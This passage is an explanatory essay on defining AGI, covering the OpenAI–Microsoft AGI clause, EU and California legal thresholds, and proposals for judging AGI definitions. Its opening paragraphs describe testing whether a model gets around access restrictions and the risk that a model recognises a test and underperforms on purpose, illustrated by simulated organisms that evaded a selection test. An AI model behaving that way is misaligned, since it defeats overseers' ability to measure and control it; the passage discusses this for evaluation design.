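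Experiments could show which consideration matters more for a given kind of system. Testers could give several models the same 100 harmless but difficult outcomes to achieve, first with full internet access and then with restricted access. Suppose an older model achieves 40 with full access and 4 with restricted access. If a much more capable model achieves 70 and 6, the restrictions are working, and greater intelligence does little to overcome them. If it achieves 70 and 50, it has found ways around most of the restrictions. Testers should also record how the model succeeded. If it used an email account they had given it, they have a reason to withdraw the account, but its use of a connection nobody knew about would be evidence that the designers don't know its real options.

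A reassuring result would be less convincing if the model could recognize the test and had a reason to do badly. Recognizing a test and doing badly on it doesn't require human-level intelligence. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied by measuring each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleting any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomized the environment's inputs so that they couldn't easily detect it, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test and then multiplied quickly outside it.

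## Definitions in contracts, laws and company claims

People define AGI differently, but when a payment or a legal duty depends on the term, somebody has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. OpenAI and Microsoft faced this problem because their contracts made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) collected the public statements about how achieving AGI would affect Microsoft's rights. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

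The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the definition in OpenAI's Charter with "systems" changed to "a system". A group of specialized systems might therefore satisfy the Charter but not the contract, which seems to require one system that can do most of the work alone.

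The contract's definition is still vague about which humans and how much work. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it too early. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and could interpret the definition in its own favor.

A second test was based on profit. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

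This protected Microsoft from losing its rights before the technology could repay the investors, but it is a poor test of generality. A program that only placed advertisements could pass if it were profitable enough, and a system that could do every human job might fail if competitors sold equally good systems at close to cost. The $100 billion threshold is also open to dispute, because the reported wording refers to an *ability* to generate profits and gives no deadline. For example, it is unclear whether a system earning $5 billion a year would already qualify, since it would take twenty years to reach the total.

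In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, including models built after AGI.

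The panel made it harder for OpenAI to end these payments with a doubtful claim of AGI. However, the announcement didn't name the panel's members or publish the test they would apply. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contract's definition was unchanged, but again didn't give it. How the panel read the definition could also have been worth a lot of money. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a hypothetical $5 billion a year, a reading that led to a verdict two years earlier would have saved it $10 billion.

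The same agreement also set a limit that is much easier to check. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. Microsoft described these thresholds as well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The terms changed again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032 but lost exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. OpenAI (2026) published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel.

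| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | One highly autonomous system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's systems are able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares, then a panel verifies |
| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody, because payments depend on dates and a cap |

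Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. This is plausible, but the companies' announcements don't confirm it. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported in July that the companies had revised the partnership "again", but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

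The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The public record doesn't establish that they dropped the clause because nobody could apply it. The new terms use dates and amounts of money that an accountant can check. When OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, no published term of the partnership depended on whether he was right.

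### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other systems. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so a model can qualify even if it does nothing as well as a skilled adult. This makes the category much wider than AGI under most definitions.

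"Significant generality" is hardly more precise than "AGI", and a company needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Under the Act's preamble, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developers trained it on a large amount of data with methods that don't need people to label each example. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission added a test based on whether the model's training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and whether the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

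Developers often estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would use about 4.8 × 10^22, less than half the threshold, despite being larger.

The test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech may exceed 10^23 operations and produce text, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe. A chess program isn't general-purpose either, however much computing power went into it. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is exceptionally general. The Commission's figures make ordinary cases quick to decide, but unusual ones still depend on the Act's vaguer wording.

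The Commission treats language as special because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a similar reason for thinking that language models were already AGIs in 2023. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser adds that this isn't true of people, since some lose their language to brain damage but can still do mathematics or play chess.

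The Act has a separate test for *systemic risk*, which brings heavier duties. A general-purpose model meets this test if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for generality. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

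All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can consider how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is, which tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. This test includes some of the connections that determine causal reach. The test for generality doesn't include them, so a model is equally "general-purpose" whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million.

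A model has to be general-purpose before it can count as having systemic risk under the Act. A model that could only design viruses would therefore fall outside this category, even though it might be more dangerous than an ordinary chatbot. Other laws might still restrict it.

### California's threshold and company frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also doesn't use the term AGI. It covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law still relies on generality, because such a model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

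| Legal category | Training operations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | More than 10^23, as an indication | Generates language, or images or video from text, and can do a wide range of tasks |
| EU model with systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Is general-purpose and matches the most advanced models |
| California frontier model | More than 10^26 | Has broad data and general output, and adapts to many tasks |

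California requires large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this by outcomes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must contribute in one of several ways, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Unlike empowerment, which can't distinguish a launch button from a light switch, this definition reflects a legislature's judgment that deaths and heavy losses matter.

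Thresholds for training operations are useful because developers can calculate the number of operations before release, but that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods may let a later model do more with fewer operations. The software around a model can also change its abilities without further training. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which would not change its operation count under either law.

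AI companies also set capability thresholds for themselves, which can take such improvements into account if the companies test for them. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones compares how OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also decides internally, but it publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and aims to obtain independent review. Neither company's thresholds depend on a finding that it has built AGI, but each company judges its own models, much as OpenAI alone could judge whether it had met the test in its 2019 contract.

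### Who benefits from a loose term

According to Musser, AGI was once the cause of a small, unfashionable group of researchers. The term then spread through Silicon Valley, influenced trillions of dollars of investment and changed meaning. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use it for superhuman intelligence, or for something with a soul or consciousness. Musser adds that people in AI used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance, such as a chess victory, but the leading companies now try to remove it.

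Aguilera Briones uses an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie to explain why the disagreement has lasted. In 1956, Gallie described some terms as *essentially contested concepts*. Democracy is an example. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because the word also expresses approval and they value different things. Similarly, if one person values knowledge and another values quick learning, more test results may not get them to agree on whether a machine is intelligent.

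Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that people who disagree about a concept still accept a common example of it. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general. Either way, a system that met nearly every definition would settle much of the practical dispute.

Until such a system exists, companies can benefit from the confusion. A company could tell investors that AGI is close, to justify a high share price, and tell regulators that it is far off, to delay new rules. Both statements could be true under different definitions. Aguilera Briones writes that OpenAI has financial reasons both to claim that AGI has arrived and to deny it.

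The history of the AGI clause suggests that this criticism needs qualifying, because a vague term helps the party that gets to apply it but is a risk for everyone else in the deal. Microsoft had lawyers and took part in the negotiations, so it could ask for a panel and later for fixed dates. Members of the public who hear that AGI has arrived have no contract to renegotiate, so loose claims are likely to last longer in advertising than in agreements between large companies.

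### Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, proposes a procedure for judging definitions before anyone uses them to judge machines. Aguilera Briones grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Testability*: whether competent people could apply the definition and agree on the result.
- *Breadth*: whether it requires a wide range of abilities, set out in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions.
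- *Autonomy*: whether it states clearly if a system must act without prompting.
- *Standard*: whether it specifies what the system has to match, such as the median adult.
- *Stability*: whether results will still be comparable after somebody revises the test.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
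| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the grades. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who declares that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule.

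Someone might claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. If each task counts separately, a system that is better at law, translation and algebra might qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require the whole range of abilities, so GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories would disqualify it. The claim sounds convincing because it combines the easier test with wording from the more demanding definition. Judging it therefore requires knowing which test the speaker means.

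The procedure is good at exposing this kind of ambiguity, but it doesn't determine which definition to use. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition receives the same five grades as Chollet's, although the first measures a profile of abilities and the second measures efficiency at learning. The grades are also open to dispute. Chollet's definition gets "high" for testability because of the ARC-AGI puzzles, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that competent people may still disagree about how to run such a test.

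Aguilera Briones acknowledges choosing the definitions, writing the criteria and assigning all the grades, and that nobody has checked whether other people would assign the same grades. The author also acknowledges that they would benefit professionally if governments adopted the approach.

The audit is perhaps more useful than the grades, especially for governments that rely on definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned with Latin America, where nineteen countries produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. A country in this position may not be able to build a leading model, but it can afford analysts to examine a threshold set elsewhere and reject changes that don't suit the country. The proposal doesn't require every country to write its own definition, since shared standards make it easier to compare systems and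 trade across borders.

### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that AI researchers should give up AGI as their guiding goal, even if somebody improves the definition. One reason is that the shared word creates an illusion of agreement. Two laboratories may both say they are pursuing AGI while one wants to automate office work and the other wants to understand learning.

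They also describe "generality debt", in which a developer who promises a general system can put off deciding whom it is for and how anyone will test it. The developer of a tool for reading chest X-rays has to show that it works on chest X-rays, but the developer of a system for "any task" has no obvious place to start testing. A hospital may discover that tests are missing only after it has bought the system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data, variety of goals and success on unfamiliar problems. A laboratory that doesn't specify which it wants can't easily tell whether it is making progress.

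A third concern is that money or luck can make a goal popular without good scientific reasons. The reported $100 billion test may be a sensible protection for investors, but it is a strange target for scientists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point to the decades when the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, while companies invested heavily in expert systems. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and the people AI affects.

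One reply is that a research field needs less precision than a contract. Doctors don't share an exact definition of health, but they can still agree that malaria is bad for it. A loose goal can also bring together people who would otherwise work alone. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when AI was at a low point, researchers who talked about building thinking machines risked being taken for cranks. He and others thought the field needed to be ambitious again. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant only to coordinate people can be vaguer than one that has to produce a verdict.

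Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that researchers disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that this can be useful because it lets a concept adapt to new circumstances. So vagueness alone can't be the problem with AGI. They have to show that the term AGI does more harm than these other loose terms, and their best evidence is the concentration of money and computing power in a few large companies pursuing AGI. A race to build one enormous model may take resources from the many small projects that a dispute about fairness leaves room for.

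However, rival definitions of AGI have led researchers to build tests that reveal different faults, such as GPT-5's lack of long-term memory and some leading models' difficulty with ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Researchers might have found these faults without the word AGI, but arguing over what the models lacked gave them a reason to look for them.

If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a better statement of what AI is for, but it is even looser than AGI, since a cancer drug, a search engine and a good video game would all qualify. It gives a researcher very little help in choosing the next experiment. The group's advice to set specific goals is more useful, and a laboratory can follow it without giving up the larger ambition. One that wants a model to remember what a user taught it six months ago can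 test for that, whether or not it calls the result a step towards AGI.
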